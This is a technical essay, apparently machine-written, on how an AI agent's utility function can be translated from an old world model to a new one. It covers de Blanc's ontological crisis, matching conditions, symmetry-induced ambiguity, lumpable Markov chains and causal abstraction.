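# Non-unique, degenerate and missing translations of utility functions between world models

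## Carrying a goal from one world model to another

An artificial agent that plans ahead needs a model of its surroundings to predict the results of its actions, and a goal to rank those results. Designers usually write the goal in the model's terms. This causes a problem when the agent learns enough to replace the model with a better one. The old goal may refer to things that the new model lacks or contains in several slightly different versions, and the agent cannot plan again until the goal has a definite meaning in the new model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, using the philosophers' word "ontology" for an account of what exists.

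In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* (Arbital is a reference site on getting AI systems to do what people intend), an agent has the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In a model whose basic objects are atoms, a short program can count these atoms. Suppose the agent then discovers that atoms have nuclei and moves to a model of protons, neutrons and electrons, with no entry for carbon. Reading "carbon" as "nucleus with six protons" seems an obvious repair, but it leaves open whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so nobody could have asked this question in the terms of the old model.

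### World models, utility functions and translation maps

A world model consists of a set of states, a rule for how they change, and a rule for what the agent observes in each. The states are hidden, so the agent sees only observations, which may be noisy and may be the same in many states. At each time step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the action, and the new state produces an observation.

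*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses nearly the same ingredients and adds that the world need not obey the model. For example, a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address still has a world model, even though the model is false. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. It considers environments that the agent observes fully, and counts something as a world model only if each of its transition probabilities is within a fixed error of the true one. The looser sense fits this problem better, since an agent often drops its old model because it was wrong.

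A utility function, U, gives each state a number for how good it is. It can also score whole histories, as in Levine's version. Because actions have uncertain results, the agent compares plans by their probability-weighted average utility, which can't be calculated from a ranking of states alone.

A model with finitely many states can be written as a set of tables. For each action x, a table Tˣ has a column for each present state, listing the probabilities of the next state. Another table, A, has a column for each state, listing the probabilities of each observation. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one. Both models have the same possible actions and observations, because de Blanc treats the agent's motors and sensors as fixed. These are the only things the two models are sure to share.

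The agent has utilities for old states, but its model now consists of new states. A translation map φ assigns an old state to each new state s, so the utility of s is U(φ(s)). The resulting function is written U∘φ, read "U after φ". The map has to go from new to old because U accepts only old states as input. With a map from old to new, a new state would have no value if no old state mapped to it, and could have two conflicting values if two old states did.

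De Blanc lets φ be random. A new state may go to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, so φ is a table with one column per new state. The translated utility of a new state is then an average over the old states in its column, as a commenter points out on Colthurst (2013), a short response to de Blanc's paper.

Colthurst thinks the discovery that changes the world model usually supplies φ too. Special relativity, for example, changed the range of possible relative velocities and also gave the rule for combining velocities in the new range. This describes much of physics fairly well, since a successor theory tends to come with an account of why its predecessor worked. Learned models are less likely to supply φ. Arbital's article describes a program that correctly predicts the stream of bits from a webcam and may contain an atomically detailed model of the world,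 in a format that nobody knows how to read. An agent with a model like that has to search for φ, and the search needs a test for what counts as a good map.

### The two matching conditions

The usual test has two parts. The first concerns observations:

A₀φ = A₁

For any state in the new model, the old model should give the translated state the same observation probabilities that the new model gives the original state directly.

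The second part concerns change over time, and it has to hold for every action x:

T₀ˣφ = φT₁ˣ

Starting from a state in the new model, one can predict an action's effect in the old model's terms either by translating the state and then applying the old model, or by applying the new model and then translating the result. Under this condition, both methods give the same probabilities. A map that passes both tests is called prediction-preserving.

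In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) state the same pair of equations for maps that send each state to a single state. They call such a map a homomorphism and describe the requirement as deliberately strong.

If the map is exact, the agent ranks its plans just as the old model would have ranked them from the corresponding starting point. If U is written as a row of numbers, the translated utility is Uφ, and the expected utility of taking action x in the new model is UφT₁ˣ. By the second condition, this equals UT₀ˣφ, the expected utility the agent would have calculated by translating its situation into the old model and planning there. Repeating the step extends the result to plans of any length. In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues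 (2025) prove a version for long-run reward under a fixed rule for choosing actions. They show that the value of a state is the average of the values of the states that the random map assigns to it.

The same algebra shows that exact maps are rarely available. If a map is exact, substituting A₀ for U shows that the old model, started from the translated state, gives the right probabilities for what the agent will see after any sequence of actions. So an exact map exists only if the old model can match the new model's forecasts from every state. An agent that gave up its old model because its forecasts kept failing will usually have to use an approximate map.

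Exact maps are more natural when a change of model leaves the predictions unchanged. Such changes are possible because models can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal structures, a point that W. V. Quine made famous and that Wentworth and Lorell (2025) recall in *Natural Latents*. Levine also asks whether the internal structures of two such models must be translatable into each other.

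"Approximately" can mean more than one thing. De Blanc measures misfit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise of an observer who expected one distribution when the data came from another. This divergence is infinite if the observer had ruled out something that can happen. Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, measures misfit in the dynamics by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Total variation never exceeds 1. Zhang uses this mismatch and the mismatch in rewards to derive a bound on the error in any state's long-run value. The choice of measure can affect the goal, as a small example shows.

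### The corridor with an extra room

De Blanc's agent starts out believing that it is in a corridor of four rooms. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five rooms.

No exact map exists here, not even a random one. With the rooms numbered from the left, the observation condition sends new room 1 to old room 1, new room 5 to old room 4, and each of the three rooms between to some mixture of old rooms 2 and 3. New room 2 is one step from the left end, so it has to go to old room 2. New room 3, the middle room, is one step further, so it has to go wholly to old room 3. But the same argument from the right end sends the middle room wholly to old room 2, which is a contradiction.

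So de Blanc looked for the best approximate map. He searched for φ together with a second map running from old states to new ones, choosing the pair that minimised the total divergence between each model's tables and the imitation of those tables that one gets by going through the other model. The search was hill-climbing, which starts from a random guess and keeps any small change that improves the score. Such a search can stop at a local optimum, a map that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. De Blanc found several of these, and reported the best result of ten runs:

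| New room | Old room, with probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Under this map, the translated utility is 1 in the new right-end room and 0 everywhere else. The agent still walks to the right end, as de Blanc thinks most people would expect.

He also remarks that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point. That holds for the end rooms and fairly well for the old middle rooms, which return to themselves with probability about 0.85. It overstates the recovery for the new middle room, where a round trip ends in the same room with probability 0.276 and is more likely to end in either of its neighbours.

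The dynamics show the same weakness. If the agent steps left from the translated middle room, the old model puts it at the left end about half the time, which never happens in the five-room corridor. The two models match on six of the ten combinations of room and action and differ by about a half on the other four.

Now suppose the map sends the middle room to old room 2 with probability p and to old room 3 otherwise. In total variation, the four mismatches are p, p, 1 − p and 1 − p, which add up to 2 for every p. Minimising the sum therefore doesn't determine p, while minimising the largest mismatch gives p = 1/2. The choice of p doesn't affect a goal about the right end. But if the goal were to stand in old room 2, the translated utility would be 1 in new room 2 and p in the middle room, so the middle room's value would depend on how the designer chose to measure the overall mismatch.

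De Blanc mentions one other reading of the goal, which he finds less plausible. Since the corridor is longer than the agent thought, perhaps the agent should stop one step short of the right end. The old goal room was three steps from the left end, and three steps now lead to new room 4. The observation condition counts against this reading because new room 4 does not look like an end. Rejecting the reading seems right if the agent's purpose had to do with the end of the corridor. But a designer who wanted the agent to guard a door three steps from the entrance would want it to stop in new room 4, and neither model's tables include the designer's purpose.

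Colthurst's main complaint would stand even if everyone agreed on φ. Suppose the old model is a line of ten positions, 0 to 9, with U(x) = x. The new model has a hundred positions, and φ divides by ten and rounds down. Then U∘φ is a step function. Every position from 50 to 59 is worth 5, so an agent at 50 gains nothing by moving to 59, even though the aim was to reach the far end. Colthurst would prefer the smooth x/10. The commenter replies that a random φ can smooth out the steps by shifting its probabilities gradually, which works provided there is some reason to pick the gradual map over the abrupt one.

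### How matching fails, and what might fix the meaning

Matching can go wrong in three ways. First, many maps may pass the test equally well but disagree about the goal. Suppose someone left a note requesting the left-hand one of two identical chairs, and movers have since carried both to another house. The note no longer identifies which chair the writer wanted. Second, a map may be degenerate, meaning it passes the test but erases or scrambles the distinctions the goal depends on. An inventory that lists every object in the house as "thing" contains no errors, but it is useless for finding a passport. Third, there may be no map at all. If a man has spent years trying to placate the ghost in his attic and learns that the noise was the pipes, nothing in his new model corresponds to the ghost.

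Researchers disagree about what should then fix the goal's meaning. De Blanc's proposal relies on structure, using the map that best lines up the two models' dynamics and observations, however the states are labelled. Wentworth and Lorell focus on prediction, and give conditions under which a concept in one model must be recoverable from any other model that explains the same observations. Simplicity is another candidate, either as a rule for choosing the shortest map or, as Colthurst suggests, as a preference for new utility functions that short, fast programs can compute. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues for rebuilding the goal, so that someone who values warmth, and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles, should by default go on valuing it under the new description. Another option is to avoid stating goals over a model's states. Marcus Hutter's theoretical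 agent AIXI, for example, maximises a reward signal among its own inputs, though de Blanc objects that such a signal is only a proxy for what its builders want done in the world. Finally, one can accept that several translations will remain and ask how to act under the ambiguity. Arbital's advice is to have the agent ask its programmers instead of maximising a weighted mixture of the candidates.

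## The view that matching structure is enough, and the objection from symmetry

De Blanc set three requirements for the map. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in their labels, the map should be an isomorphism that pairs off the states one to one and carries each table of one model onto the matching table of the other. If the models are nearly isomorphic, the map should nearly be an isomorphism. He justified the last requirement by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other model.

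These requirements rest on the view that a state is nothing more than its role, meaning what the agent observes there and where each action leads. On this view, a map that preserves the roles preserves everything a goal over states can be about. If several maps preserve them equally well, the maps differ only in their labels, and it shouldn't matter which one the agent uses.

### The case for ignoring labels

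For a learned model, this is close to common sense. The states are rows in a table or patterns of numbers in a network, and their order depends on chance details of training. If two training runs produced the same tables with the rows in a different order, nobody would think the agents disagreed about the world.

Physicists reason in a similar way. They often have several mathematical descriptions of one physical state, and they call the transformations between them gauge transformations. Giulini (2026), in *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics*, gives the example of N particles whose mutual distances are the only things anyone can measure. The usual description gives each particle three coordinates, 3N numbers in all. Shifting or turning the whole group changes the coordinates but none of the distances, so for three or more particles the physical state has only 3N − 6 independent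 numbers. The other six give the group's position and orientation, which correspond to nothing in the world. Gauge freedom is this kind of difference between descriptions, which people take to correspond to no difference in the world.

Philosophers of physics disagree about what to do with a theory's redundant quantities. Some want to remove them, which they call reduction. Others keep them and treat symmetry-related descriptions as variants of notation, which they call sophistication. According to *Making Symmetry Explicit* (2026), both camps agree that such descriptions represent the same physical situation. An agent that preferred one of these descriptions to another would then have a preference about notation.

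Another argument concerns prediction. Physicists can calculate electric and magnetic forces from quantities called potentials, and infinitely many different potentials yield the same forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) explains that if these potentials count as different facts, the laws fix the future forces but leave the future potential open, however much one knows about the present. An agent with a goal about the exact potential could not plan for it, because its model would not predict how any action affects that potential.

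Some philosophers are more cautious about treating symmetry-related descriptions as the same. Ehrenfels (2025), in *The Epistemology of Equivalence*, discusses a dispute between "interpretationalists", who always allow observationally indistinguishable, symmetry-related models to count as equivalent, and "motivationalists", who first want a coherent account of what the models have in common. The definition of symmetry matters too. Fletcher (2021) presents Gordon Belot's challenge that if a symmetry is any transformation that turns solutions of a theory's equations into solutions, and symmetry-related solutions are physically equivalent, then all solutions are equivalent, which is absurd. De Blanc's finite models avoid this result if a symmetry must preserve both the dynamics and the observation probabilities.

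### How symmetries multiply the maps

An automorphism, or symmetry, of the old model is a reshuffling P of its states that leaves its tables unchanged. Written as a table, P satisfies

A₀P = A₀ and T₀ˣP = PT₀ˣ for every action x.

In other words, exchanged states give the same observations, and it makes no difference whether one reshuffles before or after acting. Now take any prediction-preserving map φ and reshuffle its output, which gives the map Pφ. This map passes the observation test:

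A₀(Pφ) = (A₀P)φ = A₀φ = A₁

It also passes the test for dynamics:

T₀ˣ(Pφ) = P(T₀ˣφ) = P(φT₁ˣ) = (Pφ)T₁ˣ

Every symmetry of the old model therefore turns one good map into another. A symmetry Q of the new model does the same by reshuffling the states before φ translates them. Since A₁Q = A₁ and T₁ˣQ = QT₁ˣ, the map φQ satisfies A₀φQ = A₁Q = A₁ and T₀ˣφQ = φT₁ˣQ = (φQ)T₁ˣ.

The two maps can translate the goal differently. Under φ the translated utility is Uφ, and under Pφ it is UPφ. If φ sends each new state to a single old state and leaves no old state out, the two utilities are equal only if UP = U, which means that U gives the same number to any two states that P exchanges.

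Allowing approximate maps doesn't help choose between φ and Pφ. Because P leaves the old tables unchanged, any measure of misfit that ignores labels gives both the same score. This is true of de Blanc's measure, provided one also adjusts the second map, from old states to new. A better search algorithm would find these maps more reliably but wouldn't break the tie.

A rule that picks one of the tied maps without looking at labels erases any differences in U between interchangeable old states. Such a rule takes the two sets of tables and returns a map φ. If someone relabels the old states, the map should change by exactly the same relabelling. Suppose the relabelling is the symmetry P. P leaves the tables unchanged, so the rule has to return φ again, but it also has to return the relabelled map, Pφ. So Pφ = φ, which means that φ must give equal probability to any two old states that P exchanges.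 The translated utility is then built from averages of U over each set of interchangeable states.

No single map φ can meet both of de Blanc's first two requirements if the old model has a symmetry P that moves at least one state and the new model is an exact copy of the old one. The second requirement makes φ an isomorphism, so φ has an inverse. The first requirement gives Pφ = φ. Applying the inverse of φ to both sides shows that P moves no states, which contradicts the assumption.

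De Blanc's corridor could not have exposed the conflict, because its only possible symmetry is the mirror image, which would swap the "left end" and "right end" signals that his set-up holds fixed. In a model with symmetries, his search would still return a single map, because each run starts from random values. But different runs could return different maps that score equally well, so the agent's goal would depend on the random seed.

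The same obstacle appears outside this problem. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, studies when a later entity counts as the continuation of an earlier one, for instance after someone copies or retrains an AI system. He shows that if a symmetry exchanges two candidates, every purely structural criterion accepts both or neither. His mathematical example is the polynomial x² + 1, which has no real roots but splits over the complex numbers into the factors x − i and x + i. Swapping i with −i preserves all the relevant structure, so calling one of them "the" square root of −1 is a convention. Shkrob points to similar results about voting rules that treat candidates alike and about identical computers that have to elect a leader.

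Agents that share no labels can still coordinate if one option differs from all the others. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) analyses a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train separately and share no labels can't tell the nine apart, and if they choose among them at random they match one time in nine. They do better to choose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one of its kind. Similarly, a designer could state only goals that treat interchangeable states alike, but could then never ask for one of those states in particular.

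That way out isn't always enough. An earlier algorithm, other-play, looks for strategies that still work when symmetries scramble the labels. Treutlein and colleagues found that it can have several best solutions that are incompatible with each other. They added a function for breaking ties and proved that the modified algorithm is optimal for the label-free problem. They concluded that the problem was badly posed, because researchers had meant to exclude arbitrary tie-breaking.

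### Two identical corridors

Suppose an old model contains two closed corridors, A and B, with three rooms each and no way from one to the other. The agent has the same moves and sensors as in de Blanc's example. The corridors work and look the same, so swapping them room for room is a symmetry. But the goal differs between them, with utility 1 at the right end of A and at the left end of B, and 0 in every other room.

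The new model also has two such corridors, C and D, and the agent is in the middle room of C. Two isomorphisms are available, one reading C as A and D as B, the other reading C as B and D as A. For the rooms of C they give these utilities:

| Room of C | C read as A | C read as B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right end | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the agent was known to be in A before the change of model, it would have walked right under its old goal. It still walks right under the first map, but walks left under the second. A label-free rule can only average the two, which leaves the agent indifferent between the two ends, although it still prefers either end to the middle.

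The averaged map satisfies both matching conditions, as does any other mixture of the two isomorphisms, because the conditions are linear equations. They even allow a map that sends both C and D to A. That map isn't an isomorphism, so de Blanc's second requirement rules it out when the models are copies of each other.

### When the ambiguity affects a choice

A defender of the structural view can ask how the agent learned that it was in A. It could not have learned this from its sensors, because the two corridors produce the same readings after every sequence of moves. An agent that starts with even odds on A and B will therefore keep them forever.

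With even odds on C and D, the ambiguity is harmless. Under either isomorphism, walking left and walking right each lead to a room worth 1 with probability one half, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same holds for any mixture of the two isomorphisms. The map that sends both corridors to A would give a different answer, but it would also turn even odds into certainty about A, which nothing in the agent's experience supports.

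This holds for all symmetries. Write the agent's beliefs as a column b of probabilities over old states, and suppose that Pb = b, so that the beliefs are as symmetric as the model. The expected utility of an action x is then

UT₀ˣb = UT₀ˣPb = (UP)T₀ˣb

which is what the agent would have calculated with the reshuffled utility UP. Longer plans work the same way, and new observations don't disturb the symmetry because exchanged states make every observation equally likely. So an agent with symmetric beliefs has always acted exactly as if it had the averaged goal. Averaging at the moment of translation removes nothing that ever guided its behaviour. It is hard to see what more the structural view could ask for in the case of an agent like this.

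If a designer told the agent that it was in A, the agent's beliefs are not symmetric, and they can help to choose the map. Treutlein and colleagues count the starting probabilities of states as part of a problem's structure, so two problems match only if those probabilities match too. De Blanc's score has no such term, but one could add it by requiring φ to translate the agent's new beliefs into its old ones. If the agent was sure it was in A and is now sure it is in C, only the map that translates C to A meets this requirement.

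The hard case is when the old beliefs were symmetric and the new ones are not. Suppose that in the new model a step fails one time in ten in D but never in C. The agent starts with even odds, takes forty steps between rooms without a failure, and now has odds of about 68 to 1 that it is in C. It matters a great deal whether C corresponds to A or B, but both readings fit equally badly because the old tables for A and B are identical, and the old beliefs favour neither. Merging A and B because they make the same predictions would remove the ambiguity, but it would also discard the distinction that the goal was about.

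A defender of the structural view can accept indifference here and say that the old goal was never more definite than that. This seems right if "A" and "B" were only names in a table, but not if the designer had a particular corridor in mind, because then the label recorded a fact about the building that the tables left out.

Bradley and Weatherall (2025), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, discuss a similar case, a theory on which every glove is either left-handed or right-handed and none is both. Swapping the two words leaves the theory unchanged. A theory that says only which gloves match could replace it, but it would treat a world with two left gloves and one right as the same as a world with one left and two right. Bradley and Weatherall argue that the symmetry alone doesn't show that the distinction between left and right is redundant. Whether it is redundant also depends on what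 people want the theory to express, and "left" may already have an established meaning in the language around it, as it does for a glove factory with an order for left gloves.

### Goals about gauge quantities

A goal can depend coherently on a gauge quantity if something outside the model supplies a point of reference. Rovelli (2013), in *Why Gauge?*, imagines a world that contains only N spaceships in a line, which can measure their distances from one another. Adding the same amount to every position leaves their equations of motion unchanged, so only the N − 1 distances between neighbours have physical meaning, and an instruction to stay at position zero would have no content.

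Then a second fleet of M ships arrives, with M − 1 distances of its own. The combined fleet has N + M − 1 distances, one more than the sum of the two fleets' separate counts. The extra one is the distance between the fleets, and defining it requires a position from each fleet, though these positions had looked redundant. Rovelli calls gauge quantities "handles" through which systems couple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a laboratory case described by Maxwell. Charging a hollow metal vessel raises the electric potential of the objects inside. This has no effect on them until someone passes a wire connected to the earth through a hole in the vessel.

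The second fleet's arrival allows "stay at position zero" to have a meaning, but doesn't determine which one. Zero could be the position of the first alien ship or of the last. If the designer meant the launch site, the goal was always about distance from it, and the old model lacked the launch site.

The problem with picking out a value by its role is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can define a newton as the force that accelerates a kilogram at one metre per second squared. But no such definition can single out a value of the electromagnetic potential, because infinitely many other values play the same role.

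W. V. Quine had reached a similar conclusion about language. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and the linguist can make each choice fit everything the speakers are disposed to say by adjusting the translation of other words. Quine held that incompatible translation manuals could all fit the evidence, and that there was no further fact about which was right. The linguist can use either manual, since conversation goes equally well with both, but the agent in the corridor has to walk one way or the other.

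A difference that looks redundant in one theory can also matter in a later one. In the late nineteenth century, Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz rewrote Maxwell's equations without potentials, and physicists came to regard the result as the same theory. In 1959, Aharonov and Bohm considered charged quantum particles passing on either side of a shielded magnetic coil. The magnetic field outside the coil is zero whatever the current. Yet the standard quantum treatment predicts that changing the current shifts the pattern the particles make on a screen, and experiments from 1960 onwards appeared to confirm this. Philosophers still dispute whether the effect makes the potential real. Either way, an agent that had rewritten its goals in terms of the local field alone would have lost a distinction that its next model could use to predict observations. Potentials related by a gauge transformation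 remain indistinguishable even in the quantum theory, so the structural view is still tenable for them.

### Goals that agree until the dynamics change

Inferring goals from behaviour raises a closely related problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which reward functions would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. A reward function here gives each step a number based on the state, the action and the next state.

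Knowing all the best actions in every state still leaves many possible reward functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that one can assign the states any new long-run values, provided that the rewards make the best actions achieve those values exactly and all other actions fall short. Even knowing the long-run value of every action in every state doesn't fully determine the rewards, because one can raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

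This freedom is harmless while the dynamics stay fixed. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each gives an average of 1, and so does a reward of −9 for X and 11 for Y. If the dynamics change so that X follows nine times in ten, the first reward function still gives an average of 1, while the second gives −7.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the new average can be anything. For any choice of target values, one for each action in each state, some reward function agrees with the true one on all averages under the old dynamics and hits the target wherever the new dynamics differ. For each state and action, the rewards for the possible outcomes have to satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

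The full result relies on rewards that can depend on the next state, separately for each state and action. A utility function over states is more constrained, because it must assign X the same value however the agent got there. But the example with X and Y uses only a utility over states, so the weaker problem remains. It also appears in the corridors, where the original goal and its averaged version lead to the same behaviour with even odds, but to different behaviour once failed steps let the agent tell C from D.

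So the old model's success in guiding behaviour is weak evidence that a translated goal is the intended one. Behaviour from more than one environment is better evidence, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that combining it can reduce the ambiguity. In the corridor example, once the agent has learned to tell C from D, a single demonstration by the designer in C would show which way to walk.

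## Mapping a detailed model onto a coarse one

A goal can have several translations even when neither model has a symmetry. A new model is often more detailed than the old one, so the map between them groups many detailed states into a few coarse ones, which is called coarse-graining. Several different groupings may reproduce the old model exactly.

### When a grouping gives a proper model

In the textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, Kemeny and Snell (1976) ask when one can group the states of a chain and still treat the result as a chain. A chain here is a model without actions, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. They call a chain lumpable for a given grouping if, for any two groups K and L, every state in K has the same total probability of moving into L. Writing p(i → j) for the probability of moving from state i to state j, the condition is that

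Σ p(i → j), summed over all j in L, is the same for every i in K.

The shared value is the coarse chain's probability of moving from K to L.

Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which is rainy, nice or snowy. The chance of a nice day is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so one can group rain and snow as "bad" weather. Grouping nice days with snowy ones doesn't work, because the chance of rain is 1/2 after a nice day but 1/4 after a snowy one. Someone who knew only that today was "not rainy" could improve the forecast by checking the weather on earlier days, whereas in a Markov chain earlier states add no information once the current state is known.

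If φ sends each detailed state to a single coarse state, the dynamics condition T₀φ = φT₁ is Kemeny and Snell's condition plus the requirement that the shared probabilities equal those in the old model's table. The dynamics condition has to hold for each action.

A detailed model can have many valid groupings of its states. Jacobi and Görnerup (2007), in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*, give an eight-state chain with ten valid groupings, including the two trivial ones that put all the states in one group or each state in its own. Four of the ten have five groups each, and none of these four is a finer version of another. If a model's state never changes, every grouping is valid, so a ten-state model of this kind has 115,975 valid groupings.

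### One switch or two

Suppose the old model contains one hidden switch, which flips between on and off with probability 0.1 at each step. The goal is for the switch to be on, so U is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The new model contains two hidden bits, x and y, which flip independently, each with probability 0.1. For now the agent can only wait, and its sensors show nothing about the switch or the bits.

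Grouping the four detailed states by x reproduces the old model. If both bits are off, x can turn on alone, with probability 0.09, or together with y, with probability 0.01, for a total of 0.1. If only y is on, x can turn on while y stays on or turns off, and the total is again 0.1. The same calculation works for grouping by y. Both groupings therefore match the old model's dynamics exactly, but they differ on whether the switch is on in the two states where only one bit is on.

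Matching does rule out some readings. If "on" meant that x differs from y, the state would change whenever exactly one bit flips, which has probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. This grouping passes Kemeny and Snell's test, but the resulting chain isn't the old one. Reading "on" as "both bits are on" doesn't give a Markov chain, because the chance of turning on is 0.01 when both bits are off and 0.09 when one is on.

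So far x and y are interchangeable, so a defender of the structural view could say that the choice between them is only a matter of labels. If we add a third bit, z, which at each step takes the value x had one step earlier, like a lamp that responds to its switch with a delay, then no reshuffling of the eight states exchanges x and y any more, because z depends on x and not on y. Yet grouping by x and grouping by y both still match the old model exactly, since the old model has nothing corresponding to z. The matching conditions give no reason to prefer x as the switch just because it controls something, and the designer may have meant y.

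If the old model had also included the lamp, reading the switch as y would have failed, because the lamp follows x. An old model with more relations therefore allows fewer rival readings. Some can still remain, since the new model might contain two switches, each with its own lamp.

### Mixtures and the constant map

As with the two corridors, any mixture of two solutions is also a solution, because the matching conditions are linear. So if there are two different solutions, there are infinitely many.

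Another solution ignores the detailed model altogether. Let π be a long-run distribution of the old model, meaning one that its dynamics leave unchanged (T₀π = π). For the switch, π gives even odds of on and off. Now let φ send every detailed state to π. Translating and then applying the old model gives π, and so does applying the detailed model and then translating. The condition therefore holds for any detailed model, but the translated utility is the same in every state, so the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another.

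The translated utilities under four of the solutions are:

| Detailed state | Grouping by x | Grouping by y | Equal mixture of the two | Constant map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only x on | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only y on | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

One can list every solution. Let X be +1 when x is on and −1 when it is off, and define Y in the same way. The dynamics condition holds exactly when the map's probability of "on" is

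1/2 + aX + bY, with |a| + |b| ≤ 1/2.

This is because the old switch's lead over even odds shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8), so the translated lead has to shrink at the same rate. The expected values of X and Y do, but the expected value of XY, which records whether the bits agree, shrinks to 0.64 of its size, so XY can't appear in the translation. Setting a to 1/2 and b to 0 gives the grouping by x, and setting both to 0 gives the constant map. Every solution is a mixture of x, y and the same two bits with "on" and "off" exchanged. Adding z doesn't change this, since X and Y are still the only quantities that shrink at the right rate. Jacobi and Görnerup's method for finding groupings uses the same idea. It finds quantities whose expected value changes by a fixed factor at each step, then groups the states on which those quantities agree.

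De Blanc's score would penalise the constant map, because one can't imitate the new model well through a map that sends every state to the same place. But grouping by x and grouping by y get equal scores in the two-bit model, because each keeps one bit and loses the other.

### What observations and actions rule out

If both models gain a button or a sensor, the way the addition works in the detailed model determines which maps remain. In every row below, the agent can wait as before.

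| In the old model | In the detailed model | Maps that still match exactly |
|---|---|---|
| A button flips the switch with probability 0.9 | It flips x with probability 0.9 and leaves y to flip as usual | x, x read backwards, and their mixtures, including the constant map |
| The same button | It flips each bit with probability 0.9 | All the earlier solutions |
| A button turns the switch on | It turns x on and leaves y to flip as usual | x only |
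| The same button | It turns both bits on | x, y and their mixtures, but not the constant map |
| A sensor lights up with probability 0.9 if the switch is on and 0.1 if it is off | It responds to x in the same way | x only |
| The same sensor | It lights up with probability 0.9 if both bits are on, 0.5 if one is, and 0.1 if neither is | The equal mixture only |

The constant map still works when a button flips the switch, because flipping doesn't change even odds. It fails when an action moves the old model towards a particular state. It therefore fails in de Blanc's corridor, where no distribution over the rooms stays the same both when the agent keeps moving left and when it keeps moving right.

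When the button flips both bits, the ambiguity affects what the agent should do. Suppose the designer has told the agent that x is on and y is off. The agent should wait if "on" means x and press the button if it means y.

Observations constrain the choice of map more strongly. Exact maps preserve forecasts, so if two of them translated some state differently, the old model would contain two different distributions over its states with identical forecasts for every sequence of actions. If the old model contains no such pair, at most one exact map exists. This is a strong point in favour of the matching view, because exact matching leaves a goal ambiguous only if the goal concerns something that never affected the old model's forecasts.

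But the only map that matches may not be the one the designer intended. With the sensor in the last row, the agent would have to count one bit being on as half a success. A designer who meant x would count it as either a complete success or no success, depending on which bit was on.

The guarantee also covers only exact maps. Suppose the sensor really lights up with probability 0.9 when at least one bit is on, and 0.1 otherwise. Then no exact map exists. Grouping by x misstates the sensor's probability by 0.8 when only y is on, and grouping by y does the same when only x is on. Reading "on" as "at least one bit is on" gets the sensor right and misstates the dynamics by at most 0.09. In total variation, this reading fits much better than x or y, even though the designer may have meant one particular bit.

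### Requiring maps to respect interventions

A closely related problem in the study of causation is to determine when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. In a causal model, an equation gives each variable's value in terms of other variables and random noise. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, as when someone holds a switch in the "on" position. A coarse model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one when it gives the right results for interventions on the detailed model.

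Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave a definition on which much of the later work builds. An exact transformation has a map τ from detailed states to coarse states and a map ω from detailed interventions to coarse ones. For every allowed intervention i, it requires

τ(P(detailed states, given i)) = P(coarse states, given ω(i)).

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarse model. Every coarse intervention has to be the translation, under the map ω, of at least one detailed intervention. If one detailed intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation has to extend the other's translation too.

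Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate the requirement with cholesterol. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and change the risk in opposite directions, so a coarse model containing only the total can't correctly predict the effect of raising it.

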